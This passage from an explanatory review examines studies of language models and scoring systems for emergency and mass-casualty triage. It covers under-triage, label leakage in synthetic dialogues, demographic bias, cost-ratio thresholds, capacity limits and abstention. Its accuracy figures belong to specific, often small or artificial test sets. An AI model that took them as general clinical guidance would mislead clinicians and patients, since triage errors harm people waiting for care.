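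All these figures measure agreement with nurses, who can be wrong. Physicians who reviewed the first 100 cases agreed with the nurse's level in 74. If the physicians were correct and that rate holds for the remaining cases, a model that disagreed with nurses in 26% of cases could be right anywhere from 48% to 100% of the time. It would be right 100% of the time if its disagreements corrected every nurse mistake, and 48% if it repeated all those mistakes and every disagreement added a new one.

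A model trained on nurses' labels also learns the nurses' habits. Aljohani and colleagues report that over-triage at ESI level 3 routinely exceeded 25% at this hospital. When they gave the tuned model passages from the official ESI handbook, its disagreement with the nurses rose to 66%, mainly because it over-triaged more. The extra text probably made the model less accurate, but in some cases the nurse could have been wrong to depart from the handbook.

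*Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (2026) lists standards that depend less on opinion: whether the patient needed a life-saving intervention, needed critical care or died. These are better for finding missed emergencies, but treatment can change the outcome, so a child who recovers after early treatment may look like a false alarm.

### Written cases and a simulated pilgrimage

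*ChatGPT's performance before and after teaching in mass casualty incident triage* (Gan, Uddin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of a language model on mass-casualty cases, now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT-3.5 answered a questionnaire with 15 casualties and put four (27%) in the right category. After the researchers explained the START protocol in the same chat, it put 12 (80%) in the right category and over-triaged the other three. Medical students had averaged 64.3% on the same questionnaire.

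With 15 cases, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 93%. ChatGPT identified all four red casualties, but a system that misses a third of red casualties would do the same about one time in five. The correct answers came from START itself, so the test measured whether ChatGPT could follow the flowchart. It sometimes failed to, for example by treating a breathing rate of 26 as if it were above 30.

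Newer models have done better on other kinds of written cases, but they still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three models on 150 answers each to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among the 50 high-risk cases for each model, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. As with the nurses in Northern California, the rate for all cases understates how often high-risk cases are under-triaged.

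*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) examines a setting closer to a disaster, the Hajj. This annual pilgrimage to Mecca brings millions of people together for several days and puts great pressure on emergency care. The researchers had no recordings of nurses talking to pilgrims, so they took 1,000 adult visits from an American hospital database, 200 at each ESI level, and had GPT-4.1 turn each record into a short conversation in Arabic. GPT-5.2 then triaged the patients, and the researchers compared its answers with the level the nurse had originally assigned.

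GPT-5.2 matched the nurse in 41.8% of cases when it had only the records, and in 71.1% when it also had the conversations. Adding the conversations reduced under-triage among patients at levels 1 and 2 from 68.5% to 5.5%, and the number of level 1 patients the model classified correctly rose from 19 to 186 out of 200.

This result is probably inflated, because GPT-4.1 was given the nurse's level when it wrote the conversations. Its instructions described how patients at each level should behave. For example, level 1 patients might be unconscious or barely responsive, while level 5 patients mainly wanted reassurance. Conversations for the two most urgent levels also had to be shorter. GPT-4.1 was not allowed to name the level, but it had to convey the patient's acuity implicitly. GPT-5.2 could therefore have inferred the level from clues that no real conversation would contain.

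The researchers' own check supports this suspicion. They compared 50 conversations with the underlying records and found no new clinical information, only repeated or rephrased facts. Yet adding the conversations improved accuracy by 29 percentage points. Albalawi and colleagues acknowledge GPT-4.1's use of the nurse's labels as a limitation, but they attribute the improvement to the richer context. They could test this by generating conversations without the labels and measuring how much of the improvement remains. Two emergency nurses also triaged 50 of the cases and largely agreed with the original levels, but they read the same conversations and could have picked up the same clues.

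The result is also hard to apply to Hajj because the patients were not pilgrims and the equal numbers at each triage level were artificial. In the full database, 53% of visits were at level 3 and only 0.26% at level 5, so a hospital could not expect the same overall accuracy.

| Test | Cases | Right answer | Under-triage | Over-triage | Urgent cases rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen model, children's records | 353 | Nurse's ESI level | 13.4% | 12.5% | About 22 children at level 2 |
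| GPT-5.2, records only | 1,000 | Nurse's ESI level | 31.6% | 26.6% | 68.5% of levels 1 and 2 |
| GPT-5.2, records and generated conversations | 1,000 | Nurse's ESI level | 6.4% | 22.5% | 5.5% of levels 1 and 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 after START instruction | 15 | Questionnaire's START answers | 0% | 20% | 0 of 4 red casualties |
| Three newer models, breathing problems | 150 answers each | Level set in advance | 4.7–13.3% | 5.3–7.3% | 8–22% of high-risk answers |

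The table does not rank the systems, since each test used different cases and most used different standards. The systems also err in different directions. Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, reviewed 40 studies and concluded that generative models tend to over-triage. GPT-4o tended to over-triage the children's records, but all three models under-triaged a larger share of high-risk breathing cases than of cases overall. A disaster team would need to know whether a model tends to over-triage or under-triage the kinds of patients the team treats.

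### Whether the test format causes the failures

Some apparent errors may come from how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) followed up an earlier study which reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, under-triaged emergencies at a high rate. The new study tested eleven model configurations on two sets of cases, using six formats, and found that the earlier rate was not a stable property of leading models.

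They could reproduce a rate of about 50% by putting the questions in a patient's own words, letting the models answer in prose and then scoring the answers strictly. The rate depended heavily on advice such as "get seen today, emergency department if X", which the strict scoring counted as one level below an emergency, although it tells the patient when to go to the emergency department. Removing the list of answers while keeping the original clinical wording had little effect on overall accuracy (p = 0.81).

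Other results barely changed with the format. When the cases included laboratory results, leading models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in every format. Every model rated one asthma case below an emergency in every format. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the clinician who audited the cases did not think "emergency" was the only defensible answer, so the answer key may be wrong rather than the models.

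*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) compares a model's internal features when cases are presented with and without a lettered list of answers. These features are patterns of activity that tend to appear with particular kinds of content. Features linked to medicine were about equally active on the clinical details in both versions. A separate group became active only on the text of the answer list.

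This fits the idea that the model processes the same clinical information either way and that the list affects how it arrives at an answer. It doesn't prove this, because a feature can be active without influencing the output. The two studies also don't fully agree on how much the list matters, since removing it made little difference to accuracy in the first.

A wrong tag has the same effect on a patient whether it comes from missing medical knowledge or from the format of the question, but the distinction is useful to developers because a format problem may be easier to fix. Developers should test the exact screen or message that a medic will see. If a model answers "urgent, or immediate if he gets drowsy", someone has to decide before the incident whether that means yellow or red.

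### What disaster exercises can add

Like the exercises described earlier, newer virtual ones can measure how well people triage. *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance* describes 282 medical trainees and ambulance clinicians who each triaged eleven virtual casualties without an automated score. Of these participants, 93.6% gave the opening commands that sort casualties by whether they can walk or wave, though only about a third had trained in SALT beforehand.

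An exercise like this could show whether a medic has time to attach a sensor and what happens when readings are missing. It is less useful for measuring a score's accuracy, because the designer has to invent the casualties' vital signs. If every bleeding casualty is given a fast pulse and low blood pressure, a score based on those signs will look very accurate. Real patients, like the woman by the derailed train, can bleed for some time with normal readings. Such a test is partly circular, like the one in the Hajj study.

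Accuracy figures from other kinds of disaster software are little guide to the accuracy of triage. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts tweets, satellite images and drone photographs by relevance and visible damage. Labelling damage correctly is useful for planning repairs, but the study involved no patients and does not show whether the system could identify who needs surgery first. The system made the right decision 88% of the time, while 61 disaster victims, volunteers and officials, working without its scores, were right 61% to 66% of the time. Its reported "60.94% greater stability" means that the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.15, compared with 0.38 for software that simply took the most likely label each time.

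### When patients differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build a model and the cases it is later used on. It is a particular risk in disasters because most models are built on cases from hospitals with laboratories, scanners and complete records. Of the 25 studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed, 14 were from the United States, nine from China, Taiwan and South Korea, and one each from Brazil and Germany. Peralta and colleagues found very little disaster research from Africa, South America or Central Asia.

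A bombing can cause burns, fragment wounds and lung damage in the same person, and the lung damage may worsen over several hours. A model trained mostly on falls and car crashes has few comparable cases in its training data. The validation of APPRAISE-HRI also included few penetrating wounds.

A severely malnourished child can have a serious infection without a fever, so a model that counts a normal temperature as a sign of low risk may underrate the child's urgency. The meaning of vital signs also depends on age, since a pulse of 130 is ordinary for a baby but worrying in a resting adult. Albalawi and colleagues removed children, who made up about 1% of the database they used, before the test. Aljohani and colleagues used only children's records but excluded children who went straight to resuscitation, which left out many of the sickest.

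If a nurse and patient share no language, the note may contain little more than a pulse and a visible wound. Models that combine text with measurements then lose much of the benefit of the text, especially for conditions such as sepsis, where it helped most. Albalawi and colleagues tested only clear written Arabic, although pilgrims also speak Urdu, Indonesian and many other languages, often in noisy surroundings.

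Aljohani and colleagues tested a version of this problem by removing parts of the children's summaries. Their tuned model's disagreement with nurses rose from 25.9% to 29.8% without vital signs and to 29% without the physical examination. GPT-4o's results illustrate why one accuracy figure isn't enough. Without the examination, its overall disagreement fell from 57% to 51%, but the share of all cases in which it rated a level 2 child too low rose from 2.3% to 10.3%.

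The right answer can also change with the setting. In a tent without a scanner, an ESI level based on a patient's expected need for scans doesn't help staff much in deciding who to treat first. Similarly, a model trained to recognise people who later received blood has learned partly from how much blood the hospital had and how its staff tended to use it.

Training on local patients can reduce the mismatch, but it takes a lot of data. The small Qwen model disagreed with nurses in 42.3% of cases after training on 2,000 local examples, 35.5% after 10,000, and 25.9% after many more. Emergency medical teams keep mostly paper records, so they would struggle to collect even 2,000 examples before they needed the model.

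### Unequal errors between groups

Language models can also give two patients with the same condition different advice because of who they are. Mahmud Omar and others at Mount Sinai in New York tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient profiles, and collected 1.7 million recommendations. The models sometimes changed the triage priority, tests or treatment when only the patient's social or demographic description differed.

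This design avoids the problem of imperfect nurse labels, because the researchers can detect a difference without knowing the correct level, but it doesn't show which version was right. Some descriptions may also be medically relevant. For example, a person who sleeps outdoors in winter has a higher risk of hypothermia. But where a description is irrelevant to the patient's condition, any systematic difference is unfair, even if it gives the patient a higher priority, because moving one person up the queue in a mass-casualty incident moves someone else down.

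Newer models do not necessarily solve this. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (*New Model, Old Risks?*, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 physician-checked emergency cases, and added a version of each case with no social description. GPT-5's advice varied with the social description at least as much as GPT-4o's, and GPT-5 seemed to do worse on several measures. OpenAI has since released newer models, and developers would need to repeat the test on whichever one they plan to use.

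A score can be biased even if its inputs don't include the patient's demographic group. Black patients in the Northern California study had a higher risk of under-triage than White patients, so a model trained to reproduce those nurses' decisions could repeat the difference. None of the 25 studies reviewed by Ullah and colleagues reported accuracy separately by race or ethnicity. When they contacted the researchers behind 22 of the studies, 19 replied. Eleven said the information was missing from their records or too incomplete to use, while six had it but had not analysed it.

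The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score leaves out race but can still affect racial groups differently. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, and several US states included it in plans for rationing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. One component uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A man whose long-standing kidney disease keeps his creatinine at 3.6 milligrams per decilitre gets three points even if his kidneys are no worse than they were last year, and under a plan that favours low scores, those points could keep him from getting a ventilator.

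Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans than among White Americans, so this rule can put Black patients lower in the queue as a group. That is an error if Black patients survive more often than White patients with the same score, because the score then overstates their risk and the plan denies ventilators to people it should have favoured. If both groups die at the same rate at each score, the score is equally well calibrated for both, although people may still object to using it. An overall AUROC can't reveal the error, because it can stay high while the score is wrong for one group. Researchers have to compare the groups' death rates at each score, which they can't do if the hospital didn't record patients' race.

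## Where should the line for urgent care be drawn when capacity runs out?

To use a triage score between 0 and 1, someone must choose the threshold above which a patient counts as urgent. On an ordinary day, a simple rule from decision theory sets the threshold by weighing the harm of missing an urgent patient against the harm of a false alarm. This rule is inadequate in a mass-casualty incident, because the harm of a false alarm then depends on how many places are left and who else is waiting for them.

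### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose software puts a man's chance of having an emergency at p. If staff treat him as urgent and he isn't, they have acted on a false alarm, at a cost C_FP. If they let him wait and he is, they have missed an emergency, at a cost C_FN. The expected cost of treating him as urgent is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of letting him wait is p × C_FN. Treating him as urgent is the cheaper choice when

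p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The line depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. If it is 10 times worse, patients should get urgent care when their risk of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a similar example from cancer care: if missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, a patient should have the procedure only when the risk of cancer is above 20%.

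In the validation of the Army's bleeding app, 41% of patients at level III were bleeding, compared with 7% at level II and 2% at level I. Under the rule, only level III would be urgent if a missed bleed were 10 times as bad as a false alarm (a ratio of 10:1). Level II would also become urgent at about 14:1, and level I at about 54:1. But in the earlier bombing example, where 30% of casualties were bleeding, a level II patient would have a 23% risk of bleeding and would count as urgent at 10:1.

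The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. It also weights every missed emergency equally, although some misses are much worse than others. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, two of ChatGPT-5.5's seven under-triaged answers were severe errors, as were eight of Grok 4.1's 20.

### ChatGPT Health and the unstated cost ratio

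People usually ask a language model whether to go to hospital without saying how much worse a missed emergency would be than an unnecessary visit, but the answer implies a judgement about this. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 30 written scenarios, beginning two days after OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026. Each scenario had one version with examination or test results and one without, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. The tool had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

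In 64 of the prompts, the reviewing physicians considered the emergency department the only right answer. ChatGPT Health recommended it in 31 of them (48%) and otherwise advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 64 prompts came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The tool under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma prompts but five of the 32 diabetic ones. The asthma case appears to be the one whose answer key a clinician questioned in the later study of test formats. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool under-triaged none of those 128 prompts.

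In the asthma case, the tool's explanations often mentioned the warning sign, a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but then gave reasons to discount it. This suggests the tool may have had the relevant knowledge but set the threshold for urgent care too high. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on the same scenarios.

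The researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a yes-or-no decision. They compared the answers to find the relative weight of missed emergencies and unnecessary visits that best fit the model's decisions. A model that answers yes at a stated probability of 10% acts as if a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit, and one that answers yes only from 80% acts as if an unnecessary visit is worse. The researchers then specified a ratio of these weights in the prompt, using seven values from 1:100 to 100:1, to see whether the decisions changed.

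Their main analysis used 576 cases, including the same 64 emergencies. They tested 18 configurations (six models at three reasoning settings), and the main figure shows four, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. One of the four uses GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used. When no ratio was stated, the other three caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

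Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit increased the share of emergencies it caught by "roughly 50%". Yamin and colleagues don't make clear whether that is a relative increase or 50 percentage points. From a starting point of 48%, a relative increase would bring the share to about 72%, and an increase of 50 percentage points would bring it to about 98%.

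Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against unnecessary visits explains much of the under-triage. Their results support this only in part. Lowering a threshold should increase both the emergencies caught and the false alarms, but GPT-5-mini's false alarms did not increase. They acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, so the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. They also found that the models' default ratios, inferred from the models' own probabilities, all favoured avoiding missed emergencies to some degree. A model with a low threshold can still miss emergencies if its probabilities are too low, which would be a calibration problem.

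They could not settle the question by testing the product, because that version is no longer publicly available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions to the model. The high AUROCs also depend on the same two emergency scenarios. On a broader set of 1,248 cases, which counted patients as emergencies even when physicians were unsure they needed the emergency department, the main models' AUROCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. All the cases were written, and their information was tidier than what a frightened patient would give.

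Models differed in how closely they followed a stated ratio. GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to it with reasoning turned off. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could compensate by having clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, then choosing the cut-off with the lowest total cost on that sample. If a model always reports 5% when the true risk is 20%, this method finds a lower cut-off. It works only while the relationship between stated and true risk stays stable, and a hospital can't assume that it will when the next patients come from a collapsed building.

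Each of these prompts also described a single patient. A model that applies a 10:1 ratio to a hundred casualties in separate queries has no information about how many it has already classified as urgent.

### One hundred casualties and 25 places

Suppose an explosion sends 100 casualties to one hospital, and 20 of them are critical. The hospital has 25 treatment places in the first hour, each with a bed and the staff and supplies to use it. It can use either of two scores to decide who gets a place.

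Score A has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. It flags 19 of the critical patients and 24 of the other 80, so 43 flagged patients need the 25 places. If staff take them in random order, an average of 11 critical patients get treatment. Score B has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. It flags 16 critical patients and about six others, and all of them get a place. The less sensitive score therefore gets five more critical patients treated on average.

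With 43 places, 19 critical patients would be treated under A and 16 under B. If staff choose at random from the people A flags, A needs at least 37 places to beat B on average. Even that may overstate A's performance, because the lightly injured tend to reach hospital first, as Frykberg observed. With 25 places, if all 24 of A's false alarms arrived before the 19 critical patients and staff took people in order of arrival, only one critical patient would be treated under A, compared with 16 under B.

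In a hospital with room for everyone, A finds three more critical patients than B and raises nearly 18 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed emergency is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. With only 25 places, filled in random order, A gets fewer critical patients treated than B and more people who could have waited, so it is worse no matter how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. The threshold rule treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but in a full hospital that harm includes the benefit another patient would have got from the same place.

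Most of A's loss comes from ignoring the order of the scores. A and B could be a single model with two cut-offs. If the scores of critical and non-critical patients follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of about 0.94 would produce almost exactly these two sets of error rates. Staff could then start with the highest score and work down until the places ran out. The table shows how many critical patients would be treated on average. The columns for A and B assume that only flagged patients get places.

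| Places | Score A, random order | Score B, random order | Ranked by score | Risk of the last patient to get a place when ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 78% |
| 25 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 26% |
| 35 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 12% |
| 43 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 7% |

With 25 places, treating the patients A flags in random order leaves eight critical ones untreated. Treating them in order of their scores would reach between five and six of those eight. Reaching the rest would take new information, such as a medic's examination. Staff can't rank patients this way if the software shows only "urgent" or "not urgent", even if the model has calculated a precise score for everyone.

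The last column shows the line rising from 7% to 78% as places run short, even though the judged harm of a missed emergency stays the same. A fixed 10:1 line at 9% would suit a hospital with about 39 places but would be far too low for one with ten. When there is room to spare, the cost ratio still sets the line below which staff stop treating people as urgent. A shortage can only raise that line.

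### Babylon's definition of "safe"

A developer could still call Score A the safer one by counting only missed emergencies. The digital health company Babylon used a measure of this kind when it compared its triage software with seven doctors in mock consultations based on 100 written cases (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*). An independent judge set a range of acceptable urgency for each case. Advice counted as "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the least urgent level in the range, and "appropriate" if it fell within the range.

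| | Safe | Appropriate | Too urgent (safe minus appropriate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon's software | 97.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| Doctors' average | 93.1% | 90.5% | 2.6% |

Razzaki and colleagues reported that the software's triage was safer on average than the doctors' but marginally less appropriate. The last column, derived from their figures, shows that the software also over-triaged more than twice as often as the doctors. They then repeated the scoring with ranges set by three of the company's own general practitioners. Under one practitioner's ranges, the software's over-triage rate was 16%, against about 6% for the doctors.

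The software penalized over-triage when selecting its advice, and reporting appropriateness separately let readers work out the difference. The definition was defensible for a service that sends people to a doctor's office or a pharmacy. But in the example with 100 casualties, software that classified everyone as urgent would be 100% safe by this measure. If staff then filled the 25 places at random, they would treat, on average, five of the 20 critical patients.

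### Net benefit under a capacity limit

Net benefit is a better measure because it counts both kinds of error. According to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, the formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

where TP is the number of true positives (here, critical patients whom the score flags), FP is the number of false alarms, n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold probability. At a cost ratio of 10:1, p_t is 1/11 and the last fraction is 1/10, so ten false alarms cancel out one true positive. Score A's net benefit is 0.19 − 0.024 = 0.166, and B's is 0.16 − 0.006 = 0.154. On this calculation A is slightly better, because the formula assumes that everyone above the line gets treatment.

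Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) drop that assumption in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*. They calculate "realized net benefit", the net benefit a hospital can achieve with the resources it has. For the 25 places, this means counting only the people who get one. A's net benefit falls to 0.097 if the places are filled in random order, while B's stays at 0.154. Ranking everyone by score gives 0.157.

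Singh and colleagues distinguish an absolute limit, such as having only three intensive-care beds, from a relative limit, which a hospital can stretch with trade-offs. For instance, it might convert surgical beds to intensive care for very high-risk patients. In their case studies, stretching the limit recovered some of the lost benefit, but each false alarm carried a higher penalty.

The same thing can happen in the example. Suppose the hospital could open ten more places by postponing other patients' operations. The next ten people in the ranked queue would include just under two critical patients and just over eight others. The extra places are worth opening if a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if postponing the operations does so much harm that the ratio falls to 3:1. The line for these beds would then be 25%, so the hospital could still open one for a new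 arrival with a score above that.

Planners can do these calculations before anyone uses the model on patients, and repeat them for several levels of staffing and supplies. The results depend heavily on the assumed number of casualties and on how staff choose among the people flagged, so a single figure for net benefit in a disaster plan would be misleading.

### Treating those who would gain most

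Net benefit as used here counts every critical patient who gets a place equally, but some of these patients would recover without a place, and others would die even with one. Ranking by risk alone could put people who belong in the expectant category at the front of the queue.

Jin, Frock and colleagues (2024), in *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties*, rank casualties by how they are likely to respond to treatment. Their neural network takes ten minutes of heart rate and blood pressure readings and forecasts both for the next hour under four options: no fluid, one unit at once, one unit after half an hour, or two units in succession. The algorithm picks the option that brings the casualty back into a healthy range with the least fluid. It gives priority to people who need one unit, then to those who need two. It gives no fluid to people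 it predicts would recover without any, or would not recover even with two units.

Jin and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated casualties in groups of 32, each of whom had been bleeding from a limb until someone applied a tourniquet. They compared it with a simplified version of a US military guideline, under which anyone outside the healthy range gets a unit of fluid, and a second if the first hasn't worked. On average, about 12 of the 32 recovered with no fluid at all, but under the guideline they still received some if supplies allowed. The algorithm restored 7% more casualties than the guideline when two units were available and 37% more with 24 units, but had no advantage with 40. They also report a gain of 46%, but that comes from groups of only four casualties sharing two units, where results varied widely.

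These results show how much good forecasts could help if they held up in real patients. The training and test data came from the same mathematical model of the heart and lungs, so the test could not reveal whether that model is accurate for real people. The outcome measured was heart rate and blood pressure after an hour, not survival. Some of the gain may also come from giving priority to people who need one unit, which the guideline, as the researchers describe it, does not do.

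The test also left out people like the woman beside the derailed train, because it included only casualties with abnormal vital signs whose bleeding a tourniquet could stop. Jin and colleagues separately tried to detect hidden bleeding by checking whether simulated casualties were doing worse than forecast. This method classified over 90% of cases correctly, but only with readings from the end of the hour of treatment.

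### Re-triage as supplies change

The line also has to move during an incident as capacity changes. If a second hospital takes on enough work to free ten places, the last patient in the ranked example to get care has a 12% risk instead of 26%. The team can make this change without re-examining the casualties if it has kept their scores in order. If a generator fails and only ten places remain, the same list shows who should get them.

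Changes in patients' conditions are harder to deal with because they require new readings. Jin and colleagues' algorithm repeats its forecasts after 30 minutes and can cancel a second unit that a casualty turns out not to need. Reassessing more often can put too many patients at the front of the queue, so it may not be safer.

Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026) encountered this problem in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, which simulated an Indian hospital's outpatient department with 368 synthetic patients and six doctors. Their system checked medical histories for hidden risks and reassessed all waiting patients every five minutes. They compared it with fixed rules that set each patient's priority once, at registration, and with seeing patients in order of arrival.

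| | Order of arrival | Fixed rules | AI with reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the critical group | 13 | 13 | 25 |
| Average wait, critical | 36.1 min | 0.9 min | 7.5 min |
| Patients in the high-urgency group | 36 | 36 | 178 |
| Average wait, high urgency | 31.8 min | 1.1 min | 52.2 min |
| Patients seen per hour | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.4 |

Almost half of all patients were labelled high-urgency, so the label no longer shortened anyone's wait by much. High-urgency patients waited longer than they would have if the hospital had ignored urgency.

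Gupta and colleagues argue that the system found urgent cases that the fixed rules had missed. If so, the comparison would be unfair to the AI, because the wait of 0.9 minutes covers only the 13 patients classed as critical under the rules. Any other urgent patients waited in the lower groups, where the average wait was as long as 86 minutes. A fairer comparison would track the same 25 patients under all three methods.

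The simulation can't show whether the upgrades were right, though, because the researchers programmed the patients' deterioration. Each medium-urgency patient had a 3% chance of getting worse at every check, so someone who waited two hours had about an even chance of being upgraded. Longer waits led to more upgrades, which lengthened the queue in the top category. A disaster team could limit this by downgrading patients as well as upgrading them, and by ranking patients within each colour.

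### Another clinician or a better score

The number of patients seen per hour barely changed in that simulation because the same six doctors treated them, whatever order they were seen in. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the doctors become the bottleneck once the software has upgraded so many people. A similar bottleneck would limit even a triage score that identified critical patients perfectly.

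The 100-casualty example gives a rough idea of when extra staff help more than extra accuracy. Suppose Score A is used, there are 25 treatment places in the first hour, and patients are treated in random order. If one more clinician added five places, about two more critical patients would be treated. Raising A's sensitivity from 95% to 100% would add only 0.3, because the extra patient it finds would join a queue that is already too long. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 30% to 20% would add about 2.5, slightly more than adding the clinician would.

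With Score B, everyone flagged already has a place, so the extra clinician would have to search for four critical patients among 78 unflagged people. If she chose whom to examine at random, she would find 0.3 critical patients on average. Raising B's sensitivity to 90% would identify two more.

If staff rank people by score, whether a better score or the additional clinician helps more depends on how severe the shortage is. With ten places, 9.2 already go to critical patients, so even a perfect score could reach less than one more, while the clinician's five additional places would reach more than three. With 25 places, the clinician would reach about one more critical patient and a perfect score more than three. Better ranking helps most when there are roughly as many places as critical patients, because each false alarm near the top of the list then displaces someone who needed the place.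 Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the largest gains at intermediate supplies of fluid.

The clinician could also check the software's ranking instead of treating people. At one minute each, checking the 43 people flagged by Score A would take most of the first hour, and the hospital would lose most of her five places. That could still be worthwhile if she found the critical patients whom the score had ranked too low, but the last people on her list would have waited 43 minutes by the time she finished.

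## When should a system withhold or qualify its recommendation?

Every casualty in the examples so far got a score. Developers can also have the software withhold a recommendation in some cases, which machine-learning papers call abstention or rejection. A qualified recommendation comes with a stated uncertainty, range, missing item or condition, such as "at least yellow, blood pressure missing". A system's coverage is the share of cases on which it gives an answer.

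When a system withholds a recommendation, the patient still has to wait while a clinician decides, and placing that patient at the back of the queue amounts to assigning a low priority. Withholding can also affect clinicians' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians missed more cases when the software withheld some of its predictions. Whether withholding is safer than giving a recommendation depends on why the system is uncertain and who is free to take the case.

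### Four reasons to hold back

| Reason | Example | What the system should show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or contradictory inputs | The blood pressure cuff fails | A qualified answer that names the missing reading or the conflict |
| A case unlike the training data | A child, when the model learned from adults | No score, only the vital signs and any fixed danger rules |
| A probability close to the threshold | A risk of 9% when the line is at 9% | The risk and both possible levels |
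| No authority to decide | A casualty who may belong in the expectant category | No category, but the readings go to whoever may assign it |

A missing reading may matter less than it seems, and the software can check by trying the values it might have had. Suppose an alarm goes off when the shock index, which is pulse divided by systolic pressure, is 1.4 or above. If a casualty's pulse is 130 and the cuff has failed, any systolic pressure of 92 or lower would set off the alarm. The software can display that condition so the medic knows what to measure and which number to look for. If the pulse is 70, only a pressure of 50 or lower would set it off, so the measurement is probably less urgent.

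Free text rarely allows such a neat calculation. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had people label patients' online messages by choosing the safest reasonable triage level and adding a flag if important information was missing. They gave language models a similar instruction, but told them to default to a routine appointment when a message had no usable clinical content. That default would be dangerous at a disaster scene, where an empty record may belong to someone who can't speak.

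Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, turn missing and contradictory information into a confidence score. Their model makes one prediction from structured data such as vital signs and another from the triage note. It rates the reliability of the structured data by the weighted share of items present:

ρ = Σ aⱼmⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here mⱼ is 1 if item j is present and 0 if it is missing, and aⱼ is a weight that the model learns. If blood pressure has a weight of 2 and heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation each have a weight of 1, a missing blood pressure reading lowers ρ from 1 to 0.6. Another quantity measures how far the two predictions disagree, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. The model combines these with other signs of certainty into a confidence score between 0 and 1, and it defers the case if the score is below a set threshold.

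ρ measures only whether a reading exists, so a false reading from a loose sensor still receives the full score. The comparison with the note may catch the error, but only if the nurse wrote enough for the two predictions to differ.

A system has better reason to withhold its recommendation when a case is unlike its training data, because the model's confidence comes from the same training as its score and can be just as wrong. Some of these cases are easy to catch. For example, a model trained on adults can be set to give no recommendation for anyone under 16. A bombing victim whose lungs are slowly failing is harder to catch, since each vital sign may still be within the range in the training data. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* that "out of distribution" has no clear meaning until developers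 specify what kind of difference they want to detect. One simple test treats a case as unfamiliar when the model's highest probability is below a cut-off, but it misses cases where the model is confident and wrong.

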